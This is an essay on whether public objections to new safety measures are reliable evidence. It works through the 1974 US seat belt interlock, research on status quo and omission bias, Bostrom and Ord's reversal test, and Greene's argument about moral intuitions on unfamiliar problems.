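# Are Objections to New Safety Measures Reliable Guides? Status Quo Bias and Moral Intuitions Formed Under Older Technology

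## The question, and the seat belt interlock of 1974

A safety measure is a rule, device or practice introduced to prevent harm to its user or to others. Compulsory vaccination, motorcycle helmet laws, roadside breath tests and seat belts all met objections when they were new. Many objectors have felt that a measure was wrong before they could say why. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers disagree about how much weight to give such a feeling as evidence. Some think it mostly reflects what people are used to. Others think it draws on knowledge the measure's designers lack, or protects something that nobody had needed to defend before.

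The American seat belt interlock of 1974 is a good first case because it lasted little more than a year, researchers measured its effects during that time, and the people who objected to it won.

### How the interlock worked

From August 15, 1973, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle safety standards, required new cars to have an ignition interlock unless they had airbags or some other automatic protection. A 1974-model car with the interlock would not start until the driver and any right-front passenger had fastened their belts. The interlock replaced a buzzer and warning light, which drivers had learned to defeat by buckling the belt behind them or knotting it to keep it out of its retractor. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), the interlock prevented both tricks by requiring people to sit down before fastening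 their belts.

NHTSA originally preferred airbags to the interlock. In September 1970 it rejected interlocks as inconvenient and a possible source of safety problems, according to *Getting to the First Automatic Occupant Crash Protection Standard*, a history from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which motor insurers fund. Carmakers fought the airbag timetable, and a congressman later told the House that the interlock resulted from White House intervention after President Nixon met Henry Ford II in 1971. A federal court then struck down most of the airbag rule because of a flaw in its test procedure but left the interlock provisions in place. The legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), treat the arrival of interlocks in 1974 cars as a by-product of that ruling, presumably an unintended one.

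Few Americans wore seat belts when the interlock rule began. NHTSA's *Technical Approaches to Increase Seat Belt Use* (2020) gives an observed rate of 16 to 18%, and Marist Poll's *Time Machine* gives a lower figure of 11 to 14%. The interlock raised belt use immediately. In Robertson's 1975 study, as summarized by the Transportation Research Board, observers at 138 sites from Baltimore to Los Angeles found 59% of drivers in 1974 cars wearing a belt, against 28% in 1973 cars with the buzzer. NHTSA's own count in 19 cities found 67% against 28%. Shoulder belt use rose even more in Robertson's data, from 7% to 48%, but part of that increase was probably because the 1974 cars had the modern belt, which joins the lap and shoulder straps and makes it hard to wear one without the other.

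The gain faded as owners learned to disconnect the interlock. By the time 1976 models were on the road, a survey in the trade magazine Automotive Fleet found belt use in 1974 cars down to 29.2%, still above the 21.1% in 1976 models, which had no interlock. These figures are weak evidence of what a permanent rule would have achieved, because by then Congress had abolished the requirement and owners were free to have the interlock removed.

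Mashaw and Harfst report that safety advocates estimated interlocks might save 10,000 lives a year. That figure is believable only on generous assumptions. NHTSA later estimated that each percentage point of belt use saves about 250 lives a year, so a rise of 39 points, the larger of the two measured effects, would save nearly 10,000. But that would require every car on the road to have an interlock and belt use to stay at its early level.

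### What the objectors said, and how they won

The first objections came from General Motors, Chrysler, American Motors and Fiat, which petitioned NHTSA to drop the interlock, arguing that unreliable devices would anger their customers. NHTSA answered that these concerns were speculative and that quality control was the manufacturers' job. The agency had done little testing itself. The Transportation Research Board could find only one study that NHTSA had funded before the rule, using rental cars. Drivers with the interlock wore belts on 56% of trips, not significantly more than the 49% and 51% for drivers with buzzers. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car.

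By October 19, 1973, NHTSA had received over 400 letters, and it estimated that more than 98% of them opposed the interlock as cumbersome, inconvenient and an infringement on individual rights. But people who write to a regulator are not a random sample, and when IIHS surveyed drivers of 1974 cars, a much smaller but still large share, at least 29%, named the interlock among the features they liked least. The dislike was intense, though. Mashaw told Roos (2020), in *When New Seat Belt Laws Drew Fire as a Violation*, that Congress received more letters complaining about the interlock than about the "Saturday Night Massacre", Nixon's removal of the Watergate special prosecutor.

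The conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly made most of the objections in one newspaper column. She complained that the system added $100 to the price of a car and that she couldn't move her own car in or out of the garage without buckling up. She argued that people who go without belts endanger only themselves, and that "Big Brother in Washington" had imposed the costly gadgets. Her teenage sons disconnected her interlock after two weeks, and she cited an IIHS finding that 41% of drivers of 1974 models had found a way round theirs. *Ed Bobit's Publisher's Page*, a fleet-trade publisher's column, had made the argument from liberty before the rule took effect, quoting John Stuart Mill and conceding that drivers "may well be safer next year".

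On August 12, 1974, three days before the interlock rule's first anniversary, the House voted 339 to 49 to forbid it. Mail from constituents drove the vote, according to Time's *A No to Belts and Bags*, and members told many stories during the debate about motorists stranded by faulty interlocks. The Senate followed by 64 to 21, and President Ford signed the repeal in late October. Ford's *Statement on Signing the Motor Vehicle and School bus Safety Amendments* (1974) called the interlock an "unacceptable governmental intrusion into the life of the individual" and in the next paragraph urged everyone to wear seat belts. In a letter held in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* (1974), the National Transportation Safety Board accepted the bill for its other provisions but regarded the seat belt section as a loss of safety.

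A light and a chime lasting four to eight seconds replaced the interlock. In NHTSA's trial with rental cars in Phoenix, 13.1% of drivers with this reminder wore their belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers with no reminder.

Belt use eventually rose through state laws instead. In 1984 Elizabeth Dole, then Secretary of Transportation, ordered carmakers to phase in automatic protection unless states with two-thirds of the population passed laws requiring people to wear belts. The carmakers lobbied hard for such laws. New York passed the first in 1984, and by 1992, 42 states had one and belt use had risen from 14% to 62%, according to the Transportation Research Board. Opponents repeated the old objections in the same words. California's Senate failed to pass a belt law in 1985, citing "Big Brother" intrusion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The House*, and the sponsor of Michigan's bill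 received hate mail comparing him to Hitler. By 2025 belt use in front seats had reached 91.3%.

Interlocks have not had the same success. Congress has since allowed NHTSA to accept them as one way of meeting its standard, but the agency still may not require them. According to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*, only 32% of participants in an IIHS study more than forty years after the repeal favoured an ignition interlock, though about 80% could accept one that blocked the gearshift instead. A 1978 national survey had found a two-to-one preference for automatic protection over policies that "force" behaviour, whether through belt laws or interlocks. Opposition to the two seems to have been similar at first and then diverged. The comparison is rough, because wearing a belt under threat of a fine is not the same as approving of the law.

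### Five things an objection can be

The letters of 1973 mixed several kinds of complaint, and each kind is true or false for different reasons.

Schlafly complained, in part, that the device annoyed her and made her car more expensive. The people who bear such burdens are usually the best witnesses to them, and hers were real. An owner could not even idle the engine without putting on a belt. Whether the device was worth these burdens is a separate question.

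The carmakers made testable predictions that the devices would malfunction and that customers would turn against them. Customers did turn against them, within weeks. It is harder to establish how often the devices malfunctioned, because the IIHS history records plenty of horror stories but no failure rate, and people tell more such stories about a machine they already resent. Schlafly also said that a member of her family had survived a crash only because the belt was undone. If she meant this as a forecast that belts would do more harm than good, she was wrong. Belts cut the risk of death for people in the front seats of cars by about 45%, though this is an average, so her relative could have been an exception.

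Ford agreed that belts save lives, but he called the interlock an intrusion. That is a claim about rights, which no figure for belt use could refute. We can test such a claim by asking whether the principle is sound, whether the person who invokes it accepts it in similar cases, and whether the facts bring this case under it. Schlafly's principle was that people may risk their own lives, and her factual premise was that people who don't wear belts endanger nobody else. The premise is not quite right. In Japanese crash data cited by the Transportation Research Board, Ichikawa and colleagues found that unbelted passengers in the back raise the risk of death for belted people in the front nearly fivefold. But the interlock governed only the front seats, so this finding leaves most of her argument intact.

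People who object to "Big Brother" distrust whoever will hold the power, and whether they are right depends on the holder's record, its incentives and the checks on it. One Michigan legislator warned in the 1980s that a government able to fine people for riding unbelted would outlaw smoking next. The record from 1974 gives some support to both sides. After hardly any trials, NHTSA imposed on millions of car buyers a device it had rejected in 1970. Congress took away the agency's power to require the device fourteen months after the rule came into force.

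That leaves plain dislike of change, which makes no claim about the measure that could be true or false. One can still ask how much of an objection it explains. A 1985 study for carmakers found that 86% of Americans believed belts saved lives and 41% wore them, according to Marist Poll. Ignorance of the benefit cannot explain a gap that large, but habit, discomfort or principle could. If dislike of change explains an objection, the objection should fade as people get used to the measure, and similar objections should arise whatever the new measure is. But someone who simply dislikes a change will often experience the dislike as one of the other four, and will sincerely report a violated right or foresee a disaster.

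### Intuitions older than the tool

Few of those letter writers had probably worked out a theory of liberty before they wrote. The sense that a car ought to start when its owner turns the key, and that the government has no business interfering, looks like a moral intuition, which is a moral judgement that comes to mind without conscious reasoning. Status quo bias is an unjustified preference for an option because it is the existing one. Someone who keeps an old arrangement because switching is expensive, or because the arrangement has worked, has a justification and so shows no bias. Psychologists have demonstrated status quo bias in experiments, but it is harder to show that it lies behind a particular moral objection.

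Old technical limits can shape an intuition without anyone noticing, because people don't form views on tools that don't exist. Before cars had seat belt sensors, a government could advise people to wear belts or fine them afterwards for not doing so, but it could not keep the car from starting. So nobody had reason to ask whether drivers had a right to be able to break a belt rule, which is different from a right to have no such rule. People learned what to expect of law when breaking it was nearly always physically possible, and they brought those expectations to the interlock.

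This history fits two different conclusions. The freedom to start a car unbelted may have been an accident of engineering that drivers mistook for a right. Or the limits of engineering may have protected something valuable, which nobody had to defend until the sensor was invented. The intuition would feel the same in both cases. The same question has arisen again with the technology against drunk driving that Congress ordered for new cars in 2021.

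### What would make objections a reliable guide

An objection is informative to the extent that it comes up more often against bad measures than against good ones. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number:

likelihood ratio = P(objection, if the measure is bad) ÷ P(objection, if the measure is good)

A ratio of one means that the objection carries no information. To apply a ratio, take the odds that a measure is bad before anyone has objected and multiply:

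odds after the objection = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of new measures are bad, and that people object to 90% of bad measures and 60% of good ones. The ratio of those two rates is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. Multiplying the prior odds of 30 to 70 by 1.5 gives 45 to 70, so a measure that meets objections has about a 39% probability of being bad. Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 100 measures, 27 of the 30 bad ones and 42 of the 70 good ones meet objections, so 27 of the 69 measures that meet objections are bad. An objection therefore raises the probability that a measure is bad from 30% to about 39%, but most of the measures that people object to in this example are still good.

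The absence of objections would be more informative in this example. Only 3 bad measures and 28 good ones draw no objection, so such a measure has roughly a 10% chance of being bad. A more selective objection would also be much more informative than a common one. If a complaint were raised against 60% of bad measures and only 10% of good ones, its ratio would be 6, and hearing it would raise the probability that a measure is bad from 30% to 72%.

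The ratio therefore differs from one objection to another. "We have never done it this way" applies to every new measure, good or bad, so its ratio must be close to one. A complaint that a device leaves drivers stranded should arise mainly against devices that do, provided the people complaining have used the device.

In this arithmetic, a "bad" measure has to mean one that is bad all things considered, including costs and rights. If we counted only lives, we would class the interlock as a good measure and the objections to it as a false alarm, and we would reject Ford's claim of right without examining it. The ratio also shows only what we can learn from the fact that people object. If an objector offers an argument, it may be sound no matter how many bad arguments people have made against other measures.

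There are four competing positions on how to treat these objections. The first is that moral intuitions come from past experience and deserve little trust on problems nobody has enough experience with. Defenders of inherited norms and rights reply that these contain more knowledge, tested over generations, than any planner could work out from scratch, and that anyone who wants to override them bears the burden of proof. A third group, mostly legal scholars, holds that old technical limits often protected real values by accident, and that when technology removes such a limit, the law should consider restoring the protection. Theorists of technomoral change (change in moral beliefs and practices that technology brings about) hold that morals and technology reshape each other, so neither people's intuitions before a measure nor their acceptance of it afterwards is a neutral standard for judging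 it.

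## Status quo bias and the reversal test

People who prefer an arrangement because it already exists will object to good safety measures about as readily as to bad ones. If many objections come from this preference, they are weak evidence of whether a measure is good. Since the 1980s, psychologists and economists have tried to measure the preference, usually by keeping the options the same and changing which one is the status quo.

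### Sticking with what exists

The economists Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave a questionnaire to 486 students, most of them in the first year of an MBA. One question asked students to imagine they had inherited money from a great-uncle and to choose between investing in a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. The neutral version presented none of the four as an existing investment. In the other versions, much of the money was already in one of them, and the question stated that switching would cost almost nothing. The share of students who chose municipal bonds was 32% in the neutral version, 47% when the great-uncle had already bought them, and 21% when he had bought something else.

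Another question concerned road safety. Students had to divide a budget between safer cars and safer highways. With no existing split mentioned, 18% chose to spend 70% of the money on cars. When that was the current split, 52% chose it. The groups were small, with between 18 and 48 students seeing any given option as the existing one, so the individual percentages are rough. Across all the questions of this kind, two equations fitted the results well:

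share choosing an option when it is the existing one = 0.17 + 0.83 × its share in the neutral version

share choosing it when something else is the existing one = 0.83 × its share in the neutral version

We would see this if 17% of people chose the existing option whatever it was and everyone else chose as they would have in the neutral version. If half the students would choose an option in the neutral version, about 59% choose it when it is the existing one. That is a real advantage, but most people in these experiments still chose on the merits. Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected a stronger effect outside the laboratory, where people have lived with the existing arrangement and may have publicly committed to it.

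*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites a survey of about 1,500 California electricity customers as evidence of status quo bias. Hartman, Doane and Woo asked the customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Some respondents already had much more reliable service than the others. In the high-reliability group, 60.2% preferred their current service and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the low-reliability group, 58.3% preferred their current service and 5.8% preferred the more reliable service at the higher price. Some of this could be sensible adaptation, since a household used to power cuts may own a generator, but that is unlikely to explain why each service was about ten times as popular in the group that already had it.

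The usual explanation for status quo bias is loss aversion. People give a loss more weight than an equal gain, and they measure both from their current position. A change that brings equal gains and losses therefore looks bad to them, and so does the opposite change. Moral judgements also shift when the same outcome is described as lives lost instead of lives saved, but not by much. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, a meta-analysis of 146 experiments, gives an average effect of half a standard deviation, which falls to 0.22 after correcting for publication bias.

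Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions in two preregistered experiments, with 311 and 316 Americans recruited online. They found the bias again in choices about the investment portfolio, the road safety budget and college jobs, but largely not in the choice of car colour. They calculated that the original study had, on average, only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size it reported, and they advise caution about calling the bias pervasive.

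The effect was strongest for the road safety budget, the question most like a real decision about a safety measure. This result is harder to interpret because people may have assumed that the safety commission had reasons for its current split and that others had already checked it. Xiao and colleagues suggest this explanation, but their data could not test it. If they are right, participants' deference was partly reasonable.

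### Harm from acting and harm from waiting

Introducing a safety measure usually requires action, while keeping the old arrangement usually doesn't. So an apparent attachment to the status quo could instead be omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by not acting.

Ritov and Baron, in *Status-quo and omission biases* (1992), separated status quo bias from omission bias with scenarios in which things would change unless somebody acted. Participants preferred inaction even when it brought the change. When both options required action, the preference for the status quo disappeared. However, Schweitzer, as well as Baron and Ritov in *Reference points and omission bias* (1994), did find a preference for the status quo when neither option was an omission. Both biases therefore seem to exist, and since they usually favor the same option,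 much of what looks like attachment to the familiar is probably reluctance to act.

The best-known examples concern vaccination. In a 1990 experiment, Ritov and Baron asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 unvaccinated children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children. Participants gave the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would still vaccinate their own child. A parent concerned only with the child's survival would accept any rate below 10 in 10,000. Most participants set their limit well below 9, with the reluctant ones averaging about 5, and some would accept no risk.

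This reluctance is not necessarily a mistake. It fell sharply when the experimenters said that the vaccine would kill only children whom the flu would have killed anyway. Part of the worry seems to have been about killing a child who would otherwise have lived, and many moral views give that some weight. Still, if a parent cannot know which group the child belongs to, the vaccine gives the child better odds. Ritov and Baron (2000), in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, report a reaction that is harder to defend. People became more reluctant when they heard that the vaccine's deaths fell on a particular risk group, even though the overall risk was the same and no test for membership was available.

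Answers to such puzzles are correlated with real behaviour. In *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues surveyed readers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. They found that mothers who showed omission bias were more likely to resist the vaccine. According to *Nudging Immunity*, an article in favour of vaccinating children by default, DiBonaventura and Chapman found that adults who showed the bias in a hypothetical case were less likely to accept a free flu vaccination.

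Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, found no convincing evidence that a general dislike of acting is behind this. In their studies, the wish to avoid regret led some people towards vaccination and others away from it, and few mentioned action or inaction when explaining their choices. Jiménez, Mesoudi and Tehrani (2020), in *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall*, asked 202 women to imagine a sick one-year-old. The women rated the symptoms as equally severe whether the disease or the vaccine had caused them. Cantarella, Cantarella and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in medical decision-making*, gave 748 people in the UK identical risk figures for vaccines and for treatments. People reacted more strongly to side effects when the medicine was a vaccine, but much of this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted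 for attitudes to vaccination and anxiety about illness. Specific beliefs about vaccines seem to explain much of what earlier researchers attributed to a universal bias.

Those beliefs may include distrust of officials. Scientific American's *Flu Math* points out that authorities have their own bias towards action, "if only to justify their own existence". Someone who suspects that officials understate a vaccine's risks could refuse it without any omission bias.

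The evidence is firmer for blame. In the original experiment by Spranca, Minsk and Baron, a tennis player wants his opponent to eat a salad dressing that will make him ill. In one ending he recommends the dressing, and in the other he keeps quiet while the opponent chooses it. Ten of 33 participants thought recommending it was worse, and the other 23 saw no difference. Jamison, Yay and Feldman, in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (2020), repeated one of that team's experiments, with 313 people according to *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications. They again found that people judged harmful acts more harshly. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis of 21 samples, found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a wide margin of error (0.14 to 0.77) and some signs of publication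 bias. The effect was larger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions. So omission bias may affect how harshly people judge a safety measure that harms someone more than it affects whether they would use it themselves.

What counts as an omission can also change. Where vaccination is the norm and refusing it means applying for an exemption, refusing becomes the act (KVNF commentary, 2015). A bias that works against a measure before it is adopted could therefore protect it afterwards.

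Even a moderate bias can make objections much weaker evidence. Consider again a complaint that arises against 60% of bad measures and 10% of good ones, which has a likelihood ratio of 6. Suppose status quo bias adds an objection to half of the measures that would otherwise have met none. Objections now arise against 80% of bad measures and 55% of good ones, and the ratio falls to about 1.5. If 30% of new measures are bad, hearing an objection raises the probability that a measure is bad to about 38%. Without the bias, it would have raised it to 72%. The informed complaints are still among the objections, but we need some way to identify them.

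### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord propose one. Their main example is a medically safe way of raising human intelligence. Many people think its consequences would be bad on balance: people would get bored more easily, or invent worse weapons, or the enhanced would oppress everyone else. Hardly any of these people think that lowering intelligence would be an improvement. The argument then runs as follows:

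1. Someone judges that raising a quantity would make things worse overall.
2. The same person judges that lowering it would also make things worse.
3. This commits the person to thinking that the present value is a local optimum, better than the values just above and just below it.
4. A quantity that varies continuously has a great many possible values, and usually only a few of them are local optima.
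5. It would therefore be a surprising coincidence if the present value happened to be one of them.
6. So the person owes an explanation of why the present value is best, or at least why we should not move from it. If the person can't give one, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

Bostrom and Ord apply the reversal test to a report on life extension by the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the US president. The Council expressed many worries about longer lives, but wrote that it would not favour shorter ones either and did not regard the present average lifespan as ideal. Bostrom and Ord reply that if the Council considers both changes harmful, it should give an argument for the present length.

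The fifth step deserves the most scrutiny. It is persuasive when the present value arose without regard to how good the results would be. But if some process has been pushing the value towards the best one, it would be no coincidence for the present value to be at or near the best.

Bostrom and Ord treat evolution as the first of four possible justifications for keeping the status quo. The ratio of heart size to body size is probably close to optimal, because natural selection would have eliminated worse ratios. But the argument works only if the trait serves the same function now as it did for our distant ancestors, the trade-offs are the same, the trait had time to evolve to its best value, and what helped people reproduce also makes their lives go well. A taste for sugar helped when food was scarce and now contributes to obesity. Bostrom and Ord think intelligence fails these conditions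 too. For example, the extra food a large brain requires used to be hard to get, and food is now plentiful.

Transition costs can also justify keeping the status quo when an alternative would otherwise be better. The metric system is better than American customary units, but the expense and disruption of switching might outweigh the benefits for the United States. Bostrom and Ord answer that people easily exaggerate transition costs, which a society bears once, while the benefits of a good change continue.

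A change might turn out much worse than expected, which is the argument from risk, but it might also turn out much better. Uncertainty favours the status quo only if the possible losses outweigh the possible gains when both are weighted by their probability. Bostrom and Ord add that raising intelligence might make a population better at dealing with other dangers, such as pandemics.

The last justification comes from person-affecting ethics, the view that we should benefit people who already exist or who will exist regardless of what we do, but have no general reason to create happy people. On this view, it might not matter that future, more intelligent people would have better lives. Bostrom and Ord reply that most people who hold the view still think it would be wrong to select embryos for severe intellectual disability, and whatever explains that may also favour selecting for higher intelligence.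 Existing people could also benefit from modest enhancement.

### The double reversal test

Transition costs and risks are hard to weigh without relying on intuition, which status quo bias can also affect. Bostrom and Ord therefore devised a stronger version of the test.

Suppose a chemical that nobody can remove has got into the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to compensate. Surely people should take it. Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear, and intelligence will rise above its old level unless somebody intervenes. Almost everyone would find it absurd to put more poison in the water to prevent this. But if we do nothing, we end up with an enhanced population, much as if people had taken the therapy without any poisoning. Someone who accepts that result has a strong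 though not conclusive reason to accept enhancement in the first place.

The story separates two meanings of "the status quo", the present level of intelligence and whatever happens if nobody intervenes. Normally, doing nothing preserves the present level. When the poison starts to disappear, keeping that level requires action, and few people still want to keep it. Bostrom and Ord argue that this judgement already takes account of all four justifications, because anyone who thought higher intelligence was too risky would have the same reason to stop it from rising.

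### Lowering the drink-drive limit

Someone might oppose lowering the drink-drive limit from 0.08 to 0.05 grams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood because she thinks the change would do more harm than good. To apply the reversal test, we ask her whether raising the limit to 0.11 would be better.

If she says yes, she passes the reversal test. She may be wrong about drink-driving, but she isn't defending 0.08 because it is the current limit. If she says no, she has to explain why 0.08 is the right limit. Most American states used 0.10 until Congress tied highway money to a limit of 0.08 in 2000, and most European countries use 0.05 or less. These limits could all be right only if local conditions happened to differ in ways that justified each one.

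A defender of the 0.08 limit has a decent reply. The danger rises faster the more a driver has drunk, so each further cut in the limit prevents fewer crashes and catches more people who would have got home safely. That is a good reason to think the best limit is above zero and below the level at which drivers can hardly steer, but she needs figures to show that it is 0.08.

The four justifications give her limited help. The current limit is not a product of evolution, though she could argue that legislatures have learned from experience. Police training and publicity for a new limit would cost money, but only once. Person-affecting ethics gives her little support, because most of the people a lower limit would save in the next few years are already alive. Risk is a more promising argument, since police might spend their time on drivers at 0.06 and miss those at 0.15, or restaurants might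 lose customers.

Utah became the first state to lower its blood alcohol limit for drivers to 0.05 on December 30, 2018. NHTSA's evaluation found that Utah's rate of fatal crashes per mile driven was 19.8% lower in 2019 than in 2016, the last full year before the law passed. The rate in the rest of the country fell by 5.6%. Arrests did not rise sharply, and alcohol sales and tourism continued to grow. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the data cover one fairly small state and only one full year before the pandemic disrupted traffic. But the results are evidence against the fear that a lower limit would backfire, so our objector needs stronger reasons now than in 2018.

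The double reversal test needs an outside factor. Suppose a woman opposes lowering the blood alcohol limit for drivers from 0.08 to 0.05. Then a new and otherwise harmless food additive makes alcohol more impairing, so that a driver at 0.05 is as dangerous as a driver at 0.08 used to be. She would presumably agree to lower the limit to 0.05, since that keeps the permitted level of danger the same. Years later, manufacturers withdraw the additive. If she doesn't want the legislature to raise the limit back to 0.08, she has accepted a limit of 0.05 when alcohol has its ordinary effects, which is what she opposed at the start.

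Here, though, she can say yes without absurdity. Raising the limit would give drivers back some freedom, whereas nobody would want the brain damage back. If she says no, her answer is weak evidence, because by then 0.05 is the familiar limit and raising it would require action. Both status quo bias and omission bias would push her towards leaving it alone. Ritov and Baron's participants preferred inaction even when it brought change, and the last step of the double reversal test also has people choose between acting and not acting. The poisoned water example is convincing because poisoning people is plainly bad. Without an option that is plainly bad, the double test may replace one bias with another.

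### How far the test reaches

Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that Bostrom and Ord need to modify their description of the reversal test and clarify the burden of proof it imposes. He also thinks that opponents of a change can meet this burden in a way Bostrom and Ord missed, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they suppose.

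The burden of proof needs clarifying. Bostrom and Ord write in one place that a person who can't explain why the present value is best gives us "reason to suspect" bias, and in another that "the indictment of status quo bias stands". The first claim is weaker and easier to defend, because someone may have a good reason but express it badly, and a belief that began as a bias can still be true. Some philosophers also hold that valuable things deserve some preference because they already exist, and would deny that this preference is a bias. But suspicion of bias is enough to justify giving an unexplained objection less weight.

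Bostrom and Ord acknowledge several limits to the reversal test. They designed it for quantities that vary continuously. It is less decisive about large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a local optimum. The test also does not always favour change. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit and would mean altering clothes, buildings and vehicles, so people who want to keep the present average height can give a good reason for their preference.

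Many safety measures are not continuous quantities. A car either has a seat belt interlock or it doesn't. We could invent a scale of how strongly a car presses people to buckle up, running from no reminder, through the few-second chime that replaced the interlock, to the interlock itself. But a person who wanted the chime and opposed the interlock could reply that the interlock differs in kind because it takes away the driver's choice, and we would be assuming she is wrong if we insisted on the scale.

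The philosopher Christian Weidemann argued in 2009 that the double reversal test can obscure the role of transition costs, when the practical question that matters may be whether the benefits outweigh them. In the poisoned-water story, people have already paid for the therapy and adjusted to it by the time the chemical disappears, so their refusal to undo it doesn't prove that it would have been worth paying for if there had been no poison. Bostrom and Ord could reply that one-off costs will seldom outweigh a permanent benefit. That seems right for a drink-drive limit, but much less obvious for a measure that requires people to replace every car on the road.

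Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of technology, objects that human beings are not sets of parameters that we can optimise one at a time, without regard to their history. This objection is stronger against enhancing intelligence than against changing a drink-drive limit, which is already a single number in a statute. It still has some force against changing the limit, because the number's effect depends on the rest of the policy. A limit of 0.05 with a small fine and a night bus is a different policy from the same limit with jail and no other way home. The reversal test can accommodate this if we compare whole policies, but then there is no longer a single quantity to reverse.

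The reversal test can't settle objections based on rights, because Bostrom and Ord ask only whether a change would have good long-term consequences. They explicitly leave open whether moral constraints might forbid it anyway. These side constraints, as philosophers call them, limit what may be done to a person even when crossing them would produce better results. President Ford accepted that seat belts save lives and still called the interlock an intrusion. He could have passed the test by saying that even less intrusion would be better, but his answer would not have shown whether drivers have the right he had in mind.

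The test is still useful when a claim about rights depends on a claim about consequences or amounts. Some critics of genetic enhancement say it would give parents too much control over their children. Bostrom and Ord respond by asking whether parents should have less control than they do now. The philosopher Michael Sandel seems to think they should, so his view may pass the test. We can ask a similar question of someone who says a limit of 0.05 would give the police too much power over drivers. But if she says that convicting a driver who was at 0.06 and driving safely wrongs him, she is making no claim about the best limit, so asking her about a limit of 0.11 will not tell us whether she is right.

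## The argument that intuitions fail on unfamiliar problems

The reversal test is of little use when someone objects that a measure violates a right. A second argument for distrusting objections concerns where moral intuitions come from, so it applies to objections about rights as much as to those about consequences. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist trained in philosophy, published the best-known version in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014).

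### Greene's argument

Greene compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are quick emotional responses, such as the urge to jump in after a drowning child. Manual mode is conscious reasoning, which is slow and takes effort but can deal with almost anything. We need both, and the automatic settings usually serve us well. Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, sets out Greene's case for switching to manual mode before criticizing it. Its main steps are these:

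1. Quick moral judgements work well only if trial and error has shaped them.
2. The lessons of trial and error can reach them in only three ways: through genes, through culture and through a person's own experience.
3. Some moral problems are unfamiliar, meaning that we have inadequate evolutionary, cultural or personal experience with them.
4. It would therefore be a "cognitive miracle" if our quick judgements about these problems were reliably good.
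5. So when we face an unfamiliar problem, we should rely less on quick judgements and more on conscious reasoning.

Greene calls the fifth step the No Cognitive Miracles Principle. We may fear snakes because of our genes, people who have never been near a gun learn to fear guns from their culture, and a child learns about hot stoves by touching one. We don't expect a new driver to drive well at the first attempt, and Greene thinks we should expect no more of our first reaction to a new moral problem. In his view, a problem is probably unfamiliar if it arose from recent cultural developments, or if people disagree about what to do while seeming to agree about the non-moral facts.

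The philosopher Stephen Butterfill's lecture notes *Cognitive Miracles* give a further reason to accept the first step: any process that draws inferences has to trade accuracy for speed, and one way to gain speed is to use a simpler model of the world. For example, when people predict at a glance where a moving object will go, they seem to use a crude theory of motion so they don't have to work out friction and air resistance. A simple model can be good enough in ordinary conditions but badly wrong outside them.

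Greene also argues, more ambitiously, that on unfamiliar problems we should lean towards consequentialism, the view that only consequences make actions right or wrong. His evidence comes from people's responses to imagined cases involving a runaway trolley. Most people would flip a switch to send the trolley away from five people and towards one, but would not push a man off a footbridge to stop it. Greene's team scanned people's brains while they considered such cases. He concluded that judgements typical of an ethics of rights and duties come mainly from automatic emotional responses, while judgements typical of consequentialism come from conscious reasoning.

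The evidence for that last step is weak. *Neurons and normativity* (Dale, 2020) reviews the brain research and finds that only one of the six regions in Greene's "emotional" network is linked solely to emotion. *Brains, trains, and ethical claims* (Dale and Gawronski) reports that many cognitive scientists have rejected the underlying theory on empirical grounds. More thought also does not always favour the consequentialist answer. In an experiment by Ezio Di Nucci, participants first considered a case in which they could also divert the trolley onto themselves. Over 60% of them then refused to divert it onto a stranger in the standard case. *Some Socratic Modesty* (Sackris and Dale, 2024) suggests that conscious reflection changed their minds, although they may have just felt more sympathy for the stranger.

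Anyone who wants to discount objections to new safety measures needs only the first five steps of the argument. Those steps don't establish what conscious reasoning will conclude, and people can reason consciously about rights.

### Related arguments

Peter Singer, in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), had already asked why anyone should give weight to intuitions that are the "biological residue" of evolution. He adds that people who no longer accept Christianity as a moral authority may still have intuitions about suicide or euthanasia that come from parents and teachers who did. His main target is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls made famous. A philosopher using this method adjusts general principles and judgements about cases until they fit together, much as a scientist fits a theory to data. Singer replies that a moral theory, unlike a scientific one, is meant to establish what we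 ought to do, and that it could conflict with all our intuitions and still be better than a theory that matched them.

This goes further than Greene's argument, because it casts doubt on intuitions about familiar problems too. It also leaves more to prove, since discrediting intuitions about cases does not by itself show what should replace them. Singer grants that someone who tells us to ignore ordinary moral judgements and pursue the best consequences would need an argument for that, and he doesn't offer one at that point.

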